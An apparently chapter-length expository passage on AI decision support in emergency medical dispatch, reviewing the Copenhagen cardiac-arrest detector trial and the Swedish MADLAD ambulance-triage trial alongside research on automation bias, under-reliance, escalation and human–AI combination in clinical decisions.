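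*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such alerts help. For each flagged call, a random number determined whether the alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the control group, the software hid the alert but recorded its time. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately, the service's full response to a suspected arrest.

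| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Calls with CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For recognition, the main outcome, the paper reports p = 0.15, though a standard test on the published counts gives about 0.23. The alerts hardly affected speed either. Dispatchers who received alerts recognised an arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, while those in the control group did so 22 seconds after it would have appeared.

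At the control group's rate, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the alert group. They missed 22, all with an alert on the screen. The alerts may therefore have prevented about eight of those 30 misses, though the difference could be due to chance. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that no empirical study has examined why the dispatchers didn't act on the alerts.

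### The calls left out after randomization

The software randomized 5,242 calls, but the main comparison covers only 654. Dropping the other calls is mostly defensible in this trial, though excluding seven in eight after randomization would normally be a serious flaw because it can undo the balance that randomization creates.

Of the 4,588 excluded calls, 4,283 were false alerts, meaning the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry had no matching arrest, which nobody could know at randomization. The trial tested whether dispatchers recognise more arrests when they see an alert, and calls without an arrest can't help answer that. Seeing an alert can't change whether the patient's heart has stopped, so these exclusions should remove the same kind of call from both groups. The groups lost similar shares of their calls this way (82.2% with the alert shown and 81.2% with it hidden). The other 305 exclusions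 included repeat calls about the same incident, calls from the police, arrests that happened in front of an ambulance crew, and calls where someone had already started CPR.

Blomberg and colleagues set these exclusions in advance but did not publicly register the trial until August 2019, almost a year after it began. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as "some concerns", the middle of three grades.

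Because the comparison excludes calls that weren't true arrests, it can't show whether the alerts led dispatchers to send more needless full responses. It also excludes arrests that the model didn't flag. The flagged arrests were easier than average for people to recognise too. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without seeing an alert, compared with 77.5% of all arrests among the calls the model processed.

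Dispatchers in the control group already recognised 90.5% of cases, so even following every alert could have added only 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned for a gain of 10 points, the gap between the model and the dispatchers in their earlier study of recorded calls. If the true gain was the 2.6 points observed, a trial of this size had less than one chance in four of detecting it. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8. The trial therefore shows that dispatchers left much of the possible benefit unused, but it doesn't show that the alerts were useless.

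The detector's servers were also too small, so it processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls that came in. The missed calls were spread evenly and didn't bias the comparison, but a centre that relied on the detector would have had no machine check on a quarter of its calls.

### The price of obeying every alert

Of all the calls the model processed, 1,110 were cardiac arrests. The model identified more of these arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms.

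| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Dispatchers were right more than half the time when they concluded that a patient was in cardiac arrest, but fewer than one in five of the model's alerts were correct. The alert in the 2017 slides, which gave a risk of over 90%, is therefore a poor guide to what a typical alert meant in practice.

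Blomberg and colleagues later estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert, including those hidden from the control group. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, 22 in the group that saw alerts and 32 in the control group. In the alert group, they would also have recognised the other 296 arrests about 20 seconds sooner. But the service would have sent 1,519 more full responses to patients who were not in cardiac arrest, about 28 for each extra arrest recognised.

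There were many more false alerts (4,283), but almost two thirds of those patients got the full response anyway, so dispatchers were also worried about many of the people who were falsely flagged. Sending the full response to the other 1,519 would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968.

Following the machine's advice is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending a needless full response. The earlier worked example used a ratio of 100 to 1, well above that threshold. It also assumed that the person misses 10% of emergencies, close to the 9.5% that the control group missed among flagged calls. Under those assumptions, the machine should send help without asking the person when the risk is about 18%.

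The real trade-off is less one-sided than the one in the example. There, a missed emergency meant that nobody came, whereas a patient whose arrest goes unrecognised may still get an ambulance, though perhaps later and without CPR instructions in the meantime. A full response also ties up a physician. The 28 to 1 figure is an estimate for an untested arrangement, since a person decided what to send on every call in the trial.

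Dispatch centres can also find more arrests without machine advice. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* reports that in 2016 dispatchers recognised 71% of arrests in Copenhagen, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in Oslo, counting only arrests where nobody had started CPR before the call. The patients and the calls may have differed, but the gap between Copenhagen and Oslo is more than three times the gap between the model and the dispatchers in the trial.

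### What happened to the detector afterwards

Copenhagen kept using the detector after the trial. *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), a catalogue of AI projects from Region Hovedstaden, which runs the emergency service, reported that the detector was now permanent decision support and that work was under way on stroke and heart attack. The article's headline translates as "Artificial intelligence saves more lives". Freddy Lippert, who headed the service and co-authored the trial, said that the tool made it possible to recognise 10% more cardiac arrests. That figure describes what the model can detect. The article omits the trial's finding that there was no significant increase in the arrests dispatchers recognised.

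The trial also couldn't show that the detector saves lives, because it did not measure survival, although the research plan in the 2017 slides from Den Præhospitale Virksomhed had included it. The closest measure in the trial paper is the share of patients whose circulation returned. This was 31.8% with the alert shown and 28.9% with it hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Faster help doesn't guarantee better survival. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2026) reported in August that sending volunteers to nearby cardiac arrests did not improve 30-day survival in a later trial led by another of the Copenhagen authors.

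Later work on the detector has measured the software more than the people using it. The 2023 error analysis described earlier found almost the same sensitivity and positive predictive value as the trial. Præhospitalt Center, the ambulance service in neighbouring Region Zealand, described a stroke detector from the same company in its research report for 2024. On calls to Copenhagen's medical helpline, the stroke detector recognised 63% of strokes, against 52.7% for the staff, and was right in 24.9% of the cases it flagged, against 17.1% for the staff. Unlike the cardiac-arrest model, it did better than the staff on both measures. The service was introducing the stroke detector on the emergency line, planned to evaluate its effect in 2025, and wanted to show dispatchers the words that triggered each alert.

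In Seattle, Corti's software advises dispatchers to send less help. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reports that the fire department began using live prompts in December 2023. The software now processes all medical 911 calls and prompts the dispatcher when it rates one as suitable for a nurse line in Texas. Dispatchers may ignore the prompts without penalty. The department says the number of calls they sent to the nurse line rose by 32%, while a company press release had claimed 50%.

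If the prompts caused that rise, Seattle's dispatchers followed advice to lower the response more readily than Copenhagen's followed advice to raise it. But Seattle had no control group, so other changes may explain some or all of the increase. Nobody can say whether the additional callers belonged on the nurse line. The department has no outcome measures to share, and callers sent there may wait hours for an ambulance, which the city doesn't track. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, but has said they didn't. Beekman quotes him as saying the system's value is still "validated" in the sense that it can work, and that the next step is to use it on more serious calls.

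### Choosing who gets the next ambulance in Sweden

The Swedish trial, called MADLAD, tested advice on a different decision, which waiting patient should get the next ambulance. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied cases where at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance had become free. Only that ambulance went out, whichever patient the dispatcher chose, so following the advice could not use up extra crews as it could in Copenhagen.

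The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024 in Uppsala, with Västmanland joining for the last six months. In both regions, nurses question callers and set the priority, and a separate dispatcher assigns ambulances. The trial left out patients who needed lights and sirens because the regions usually keep an ambulance in reserve for them, and because the researchers wanted to limit the harm a bad recommendation could do.

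When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher ticked the waiting patients on her screen and pressed a button to compare them. The server then assigned the comparison at random to one of two groups. In one, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. In the other, the software calculated the scores but didn't show them. In both groups, the dispatcher then spoke to the nurses who had taken the calls and made her choice.

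The model added up the results of many small decision trees. Its 2,367 inputs came mainly from the nurses' recorded answers and the words in their notes. It predicted four outcomes, such as an abnormal first assessment by the crew, and combined the predictions into one score using weights the researchers chose. Neither trial used a large language model, so they don't show how dispatchers would treat advice that comes with a fluent written argument.

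Spangler and colleagues judged the choices by the National Early Warning Score, which hospitals and ambulance crews calculate from vital signs such as pulse, temperature and consciousness. A higher score means a sicker patient. They counted a choice as correct if the patient who got the first ambulance had the highest score in the group, or tied for it, based on the crews' first measurements. Dispatchers with the tool chose correctly in 68.3% of situations, compared with 62.5% for those without it.

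Picking at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, which is more than half because ties count as correct. Trained staff beat chance by only 6.8 percentage points without the tool and by 12.6 with it. Judging by telephone which of two mildly ill people is sicker is evidently hard, even with the tool.

The odds of a correct choice were about 2.15 to 1 with the tool and 1.67 to 1 without it, an odds ratio of about 1.29. The published odds ratio, which allows for missing data, is 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). The interval runs from no improvement, an odds ratio of 1, to an improvement of about 11 percentage points.

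Like the Copenhagen trial, MADLAD can't show whether the tool saved lives. The analysis included deaths within 30 days only in a secondary measure that combined them with hospital admissions and other outcomes. Dispatchers with the tool also did better on that measure, choosing correctly in 69.6% of situations, compared with 63.0% for dispatchers without it.

### How firm the Swedish result is

The trial ended at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because one of the researchers needed to include it in a doctoral thesis. That reason was unrelated to the results, and the team wrote its main analysis scripts before extracting the outcomes, so ending early probably did not exaggerate the effect, as stopping on good results would. It mainly made the estimate less precise. Even 1,500 situations would probably have been too few. The team had assumed a rise from 65.3% to 70.3%, and by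 the standard formula, detecting a difference of that size requires nearly 1,400 situations in each group.

Missing data is a bigger problem for a result this close to the significance threshold. Crews had not recorded some vital signs for 11% to 14% of patients, and hospital records reduced the gaps to between 3.7% and 4.8%. The researchers filled the rest by imputation, drawing plausible values at random based on each patient's other data. They did this ten times and pooled the results. The draws depend on a starting number called a seed, and Spangler and colleagues report that changing the seed alone can change whether the main result is significant. They rightly ask readers not to accept the result just because its p-value, 0.047, is below 0.05.

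The two groups also differed in size by more than chance would usually produce. The server assigned 969 situations to the tool and 876 to the control group, perhaps because some dispatchers tried again when no recommendation appeared. The software was designed to return the same assignment if a dispatcher resubmitted the same patients, but adding another patient could bypass this. The team excluded 350 situations, 200 of them from the control group, because no ambulance had gone out before the same patients were compared again. It lost another 250 because a patient declined to take part when told about the study afterwards. The patients in the two final groups were reassuringly similar, but Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

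The tool also seems to have sped up decisions. In an analysis that wasn't in the original plan, the median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the tool and 202 seconds without it. That saving is small compared with the half hour or so that the chosen patient had typically waited, but it matters to a dispatcher with other work to do. Dispatchers may have been faster because the recommendation settled cases that would otherwise have needed a long discussion with the nurses, or because they checked less carefully once they had an answer on the screen; the trial doesn't show which.

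### A test of escalation

MADLAD's confidence labels make it the closest dispatch research has come to testing an escalation rule. Dispatchers who could see the model's recommendation sent the ambulance to the recommended patient in 80.9% of situations. In the control group, where the score was hidden, dispatchers chose the patient it favored 54.0% of the time, so the advice clearly influenced decisions.

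The confidence label had little effect on whether dispatchers followed a recommendation. They followed 81.7% of the high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of the low-confidence ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the label gave some indication of when the model was more likely to be wrong. The patient the model recommended was the sickest in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones.

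Spangler and colleagues then estimated the results of two other ways to divide the work. In one, dispatchers always follow the tool. In the other, the tool's choice stands when its confidence is high, and the dispatcher's actual choice stands otherwise. The table shows both estimates beside the measured results.

| Who chooses the patient | Sickest patient gets the first ambulance |
|---|---|
| Random choice (simulated) | 55.7% |
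| Dispatchers without the tool | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the tool | 68.3% |
| Tool when confident, dispatchers otherwise (post-hoc estimate) | 71.8% |
| Tool always (post-hoc estimate) | 72.2% |

Both estimates are higher than what dispatchers achieved with the tool. Over 660 situations, full compliance would have produced about 26 more correct choices and partial escalation about 23 more, so nearly all the loss came from dispatchers overriding the tool when its confidence was high. The published percentages imply that dispatchers were right in roughly 70% of high-confidence situations, while the tool would have been right in 78.5%.

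By the same arithmetic, dispatchers chose correctly in about 67% of the low-confidence situations, practically the same as the tool, so escalating those cases did not improve accuracy. This fits the condition from the work on learning to defer that a doubtful case is worth passing on only if the person is more likely to get it right. But leaving more than half of the decisions to people led to only about three fewer correct choices out of 660. A service that wants human judgement in doubtful cases for other reasons could have it with almost no loss of accuracy, though it would take up dispatchers' time.

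These two figures are weak evidence. The researchers calculated them after the fact from decisions that people made under a different rule. The calculation counts every override as a mistake if the other patient had a higher score, although a nurse may have known about severe pain or some other need that vital signs don't capture. It also changes which patient was chosen while keeping everything else the same, but a patient who waits longer may be in a different state by the time a crew measures her pulse.

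"Tool always" is also very different from automatic dispatch, because before the model ranked anyone, a dispatcher had noticed the shortage, chosen which patients to compare, and excluded situations where distance or another factor, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold, should decide the matter. The 72.2% measures the model's performance only on cases that a dispatcher had already judged suitable for it.

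The estimate for partial escalation has another weakness, which is that dispatchers in the low-confidence situations had already seen the tool's choice, with an orange mark beside it, and followed it four times in five. Their 67% accuracy therefore largely reflects the tool's accuracy and doesn't show how well they would have judged those cases alone. A proper test would hide the recommendation whenever the model's confidence was low, which neither trial did.

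## Why people accept wrong advice and ignore right advice

Dispatchers in Copenhagen did not act on some correct alerts, while those in Sweden followed the model's doubtful recommendations about as often as its confident ones. Ignoring a machine's advice when it is right is called under-reliance. The opposite failing, automation bias, includes two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a call-taker downgrades a sick patient because the software rated the call low. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a call-taker hears gasping but relaxes because no alert has appeared.

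Errors of omission are understandable, because a good detector's silence is evidence against an arrest. The Copenhagen detector caught 85% of cardiac arrests and gave no alert on 97.4% of other calls. If the caller's account alone suggests a 50% chance of an arrest, the lack of an alert lowers it to about 13%. The dispatcher would be wrong to treat 13% as zero, because it still justifies a full response if missing an arrest is more than about seven times as bad as sending a crew unnecessarily. The true figure is probably above 13%, because the same words can mislead both the detector and the dispatcher.

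### The cockpit experiments

Most of the founding research concerned aircraft. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* In it, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced each event and what to do about it. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't.

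The eight flights included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and for another six it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

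The aid still helped on balance. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, students who had it responded correctly to 83 on average, against 72 for students without it. Over all 100 events, the averages were 89 and 84. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on which events the machine gets wrong, because a dispatch centre would not accept a missed cardiac arrest in exchange for handling a few more parking complaints correctly.

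Professional pilots did no better in a related simulation. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they could have checked five other fire indicators. On a later questionnaire, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka and her colleagues suggested that people choose whatever takes the least effort, work less hard when they share a task, and treat the computer as an authority.

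*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) gives a more specific explanation, based on attention. People doing several jobs at once tend to divert attention from a machine that has been right for hours, and each unchecked success makes the next check seem less necessary. In the experiments reviewed, people missed far more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, and the effect largely disappeared when monitoring was their only task. Experts were susceptible too, and practice alone did not prevent the problem. The review predates today's language models, but a dispatcher handling a radio, a map and a queue beside a program that is usually right works under the same two conditions, competing tasks and consistent automation.

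### Recent trials with wrong advice

No randomized study appears to have given deliberately wrong advice to emergency dispatchers or emergency triage nurses. The evidence comes from other clinicians, and most of it is based on written cases or images, without the pressure of a distressed caller on the line.

The most relevant trial involving language models took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. Forty-four physicians, each with 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

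| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups scored the same on those, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the cases with erroneous advice. It probably fell further among physicians who looked at the advice, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it.

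However, the trial had no group without advice, so it compares wrong advice only with right advice. Some of the gap may exist because the group given wrong advice missed the help of right advice, not because the errors did harm. A physician who would have misdiagnosed a case alone, and still misdiagnosed it after reading a planted error, adds to the gap even though the error changed nothing.

The same caution applies to an older mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which has the clearest figures on expertise. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

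| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, the most experienced readers rated mammograms correctly more than twice as often as inexperienced readers, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong.

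Another study of experts, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a much smaller effect. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, incorrect AI advice led them to switch from the correct side of a 25% cut-off to the wrong side. In 29 others, correct advice led them to fix a wrong first estimate. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, which partially supports Parasuraman and Manzey's account at best.

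The gap between the pathologists' 7% and the radiologists' large losses is smaller than it looks. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, while the radiologists' figures cover only the mammograms with wrong advice. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

Motivation also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online volunteers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was weaker or absent when experts did a version of their own job. Dispatchers may therefore resist wrong advice better than the average volunteer, though the radiologists were also doing their own job.

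*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports an experiment on wounds with 223 health professionals, including nurses. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while wrong advice made the participants less accurate than they were with no advice. This comparison with no advice, which the Pakistani trial lacks, suggests that at least some of the harm from wrong advice is real. The review also says that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is hard to verify. Dispatchers are badly placed to verify advice because they can't see the patient.

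Automation may not be the main reason people accept wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. If automation is not the main cause, replacing the software's recommendation with a colleague's would not remove the problem. Software differs mainly in that one fault can put the same wrong advice on every screen in the room.

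### When most alerts are false

Under-reliance has a different cause, and part of it is arithmetic. Let π be the share of calls that are emergencies of a given kind, s the detector's sensitivity, and f the share of other calls that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are right is then

s·π / (s·π + f·(1 − π)).

Suppose a detector catches 95% of emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of other calls, which is better than the Copenhagen model on both counts.

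| Emergencies among all calls | Alerts that are right | False alerts for each right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 105 |

The detector is equally good in every row. False alerts outnumber correct ones when f exceeds s·π/(1 − π), which is roughly the rate of the emergency. For half of its alerts to be correct when an emergency occurs once in 1,000 calls, the detector can wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,050 of the other calls. A developer can usually reach that rate only by raising the alert threshold, which makes the detector miss more emergencies.

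People learn from experience how often alarms are true. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most volunteers responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. That is a poor strategy when a miss is much worse than a needless response. If one alert in ten is right and a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless response, a dispatcher should act on every alert unless she has other evidence. If she acts on only one in ten and can't tell which are right, she will ignore about nine in ten real emergencies.

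Alarm fatigue, as hospitals call it, is an unlikely explanation for Copenhagen, because dispatchers saw too few alerts to be worn out by them. The software flagged 5,242 calls in about 16 months and showed roughly half of those alerts, so the whole centre saw five or six a day, of which about one was right. A dispatcher could still learn from so few that the alert is usually wrong, especially as months may pass before she sees a correct alert for a cardiac arrest she had missed. Hildt suggests several reasons for the dispatchers' reluctance, including poor communication and training when the tool was introduced, the lack of any explanation with the alert, and the false alerts.

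The software could produce fewer false alerts without raising the threshold if, instead of announcing a cardiac arrest, it prompted the call-taker to ask the caller to describe each breath. Suppose the detector above is used for an emergency that occurs once in 1,000 calls, and the answers rule out 90% of the false alerts but also 5% of the true ones. The share of remaining alerts that are right rises from 9% to 47%, while overall sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%, so more arrests are missed. Asking the question also takes a few seconds. The gain would be smaller if a caller who had misled the software also misled the call-taker.

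### Worse than the better of the two

A person and a machine can catch each other's mistakes, but on average the two together do worse than the better of them alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

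The losses were in tasks where people had to decide something, such as choosing a diagnosis. Tasks where they had to create something looked more promising, though there were far fewer of them. When people alone beat the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI alone beat people, the two together tended to do worse than the AI. A plausible reason is that people who are better at the task are also better at recognising bad advice, while people who are worse at it override the AI when it is right.

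The Swedish trial fits this pattern, since its dispatchers did better with the tool than without it but worse than the tool would have done alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a more extreme case, a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, although the model did well on its own.

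This is evidence against having a person confirm every decision, at least where the machine is more accurate, but it is weaker evidence about escalation. In most of the pooled experiments, the person decided every case after seeing the AI's answer. Under escalation, the machine decides some cases alone, so the system can give better results overall even if joint decisions are mediocre, as long as the right cases reach the person. The average also combines results from laboratory volunteers and experts, and includes AI systems that are now old. If newer models are better than people at more tasks, more human–AI pairs belong to the group in which adding a person made results worse.

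### What the remedies achieve

People who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's can't simply adopt its advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs requiring people to think before they get the recommendation reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although participants liked them less. This is far from full protection. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still gave up 38 good ones. Deciding first also takes time. A dispatcher choosing between two patients who have waited half an hour can spare it, but holding back a cardiac-arrest alert until the call-taker commits to an answer would defeat the alert's purpose. For those alerts, the software could instead record which code she had entered when the alert appeared.

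Explanations are meant to help people see when the reasoning behind a recommendation is bad, but they have not reliably done so. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer from a language model often did no better than on their first attempt, or did worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise, with one confidence interval running from about 6 to nearly 6,000. The physicians also tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so a person can be unimpressed by advice and still do no better on a second attempt. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with explanations and those without. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

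An explanation is more likely to help if the person can check it quickly. A dispatcher who sees the words "snoring" and "won't wake up" can ask the caller about them, but if she gets a paragraph on why the patient is probably in cardiac arrest, she has to judge an argument.

**Confidence displays.** MADLAD's red and orange marks hardly changed what dispatchers did, but a recent trial had more success. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on the average of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

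The trial can't show which part worked, because the physicians got all of it together. The light came from three other models, so it was in effect a second opinion as well as a sign of the first model's doubt. Physicians may have started trusting the light instead of the recommendation, which would help only when the other models didn't make the same mistake as the first. Testing with planted errors favours the light, because the other models did not make those errors.

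A centre can go further and hide the advice when the model's confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomized clinicians to see either all of an AI's predictions or only the more reliable ones. Hiding the less reliable predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives, possibly because clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. In dispatch, a false negative is under-triage, so when the software withholds advice, the screen should state plainly that no reliable prediction is available.

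Physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues still accepted wrong advice after twenty hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which medical students heard a lecture on the limits of AI and then worked through cases with a chatbot. They could not reliably tell whether it had helped or harmed them.

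A second experiment by Skitka compared kinds of training, using 144 students on the same flight simulator. Students whose training described the two errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce this number (3.31). Neither did printing "Verify" beside each instruction or adding a second person to watch the same screen. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Warning labels and a supervisor watching the same screen may therefore not stop dispatchers from following wrong advice, although the students were novices and the work was artificial.

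People seem to learn more from experiencing an automated aid's failure than from hearing about one. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who had met failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly later, though not always thoroughly enough. The study is very small and old, but it fits the finding that steady reliability stops people checking. A dispatch centre can plant wrong recommendations in replayed calls, though not in live emergencies, and tell staff afterwards which ones they missed.

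None of these experiments tested rotating staff between tasks. If divided attention is the cause, a rested dispatcher doing three jobs at once will still check the software's advice less than a tired one doing a single job. Rotation is better supported as a way to maintain skills. A call-taker who works some shifts without the software stays practised at making decisions unaided, and the centre gets a record of those decisions.

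### Why an approval rate proves little

Agencies often report that staff approve a high percentage of a system's recommendations, but a high approval rate doesn't show that staff review them carefully. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right. A reviewer who checks each one carefully and a reviewer who rejects 50 more or less at random to look busy would both approve about 95% of them.

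| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations approved | 940 of 950 | 902 of 950 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 10 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |

The two reviewers have identical approval rates, but the careless one lets through nearly five times as many errors. The problem gets worse as the machine improves, because even a perfect reviewer would approve almost everything from a nearly perfect machine.

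Measuring approval of right and wrong recommendations separately would distinguish the careful reviewer from the careless one. Twenty wrong recommendations planted in replayed calls would be enough, since the careful reviewer would approve about four and the careless one about 19.

How often people approve wrong advice overstates how often it misled them, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of those 120 (78%). But in 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and only 12 had gone from right to wrong.

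A wrong output can spoil only a diagnosis that would otherwise have been right, and at most 39 of the 120 would have been. Pathologists therefore abandoned at least 31% of their right diagnoses in these cases, which is less reassuring than 12 out of 120. The AI was still well worth having, since 477 readings went from wrong to right with it and only 32 became less accurate.

A dispatch centre can collect similar data by hiding the recommendation on a random share of calls, as both dispatch trials did, and comparing the decisions with what crews and hospitals later found. It should do this on the calls it would escalate, because a call-taker who is 95% accurate overall may do much worse on calls that are hard for the software. This would give the centre one value of L_H, the expected loss from the call-taker's mistakes, with the recommendation shown and another with it hidden. If L_H is lower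 with the recommendation hidden, the centre should escalate the call without showing it.

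## When the conflict is about values

Comparing dispatchers' decisions with what crews later found helps only when the findings can show who was right. If two patients need the only free ambulance, a dispatcher who knows everything about both may still not know whom to help first, because that depends on what the ambulance service is trying to achieve.

### Two patients and one ambulance

Suppose a woman of 80 calls from the town at 10.00 with a severe asthma attack. At 10.04 a man of 30, bleeding internally after a tractor accident, calls from a farm 40 minutes away. One ambulance is free, and there won't be another for an hour. The numbers below are invented, but assume the software has them exactly right.

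| | Woman in town | Man on the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death if the ambulance goes now | 5% | 55% |
| Risk of death if the patient waits for the next one | 30% | 60% |
| Years of life left if the patient survives | 8 | 50 |
| Calls from the area that crews reach on time | 95% | 70% |

Under a "sickest first" rule, the ambulance goes to the man, because his risk of death if he waits is twice the woman's. Under "first come, first served", it goes to the woman, because she called first. A rule of equal access for remote areas favours the man, because crews already reach his district late more often. But the trip would leave the town without an ambulance for well over an hour, so a service that wants equal access may do better to station an ambulance near the farms.

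Which patient comes first under "most expected benefit" depends on whether the service counts lives or years of life. Going to the woman lowers her risk of death by 25 percentage points, and going to the man lowers his by 5, so she comes first if the service counts lives. If it counts years of life, he comes first, because he gains an average of 2.5 years (0.05 × 50) and she gains 2 (0.25 × 8).

No confidence score would flag this case. The cost rule assesses each call separately, and both callers are so clearly in danger that it would send help to each without consulting a human. The conformal set for each call would contain only "high".

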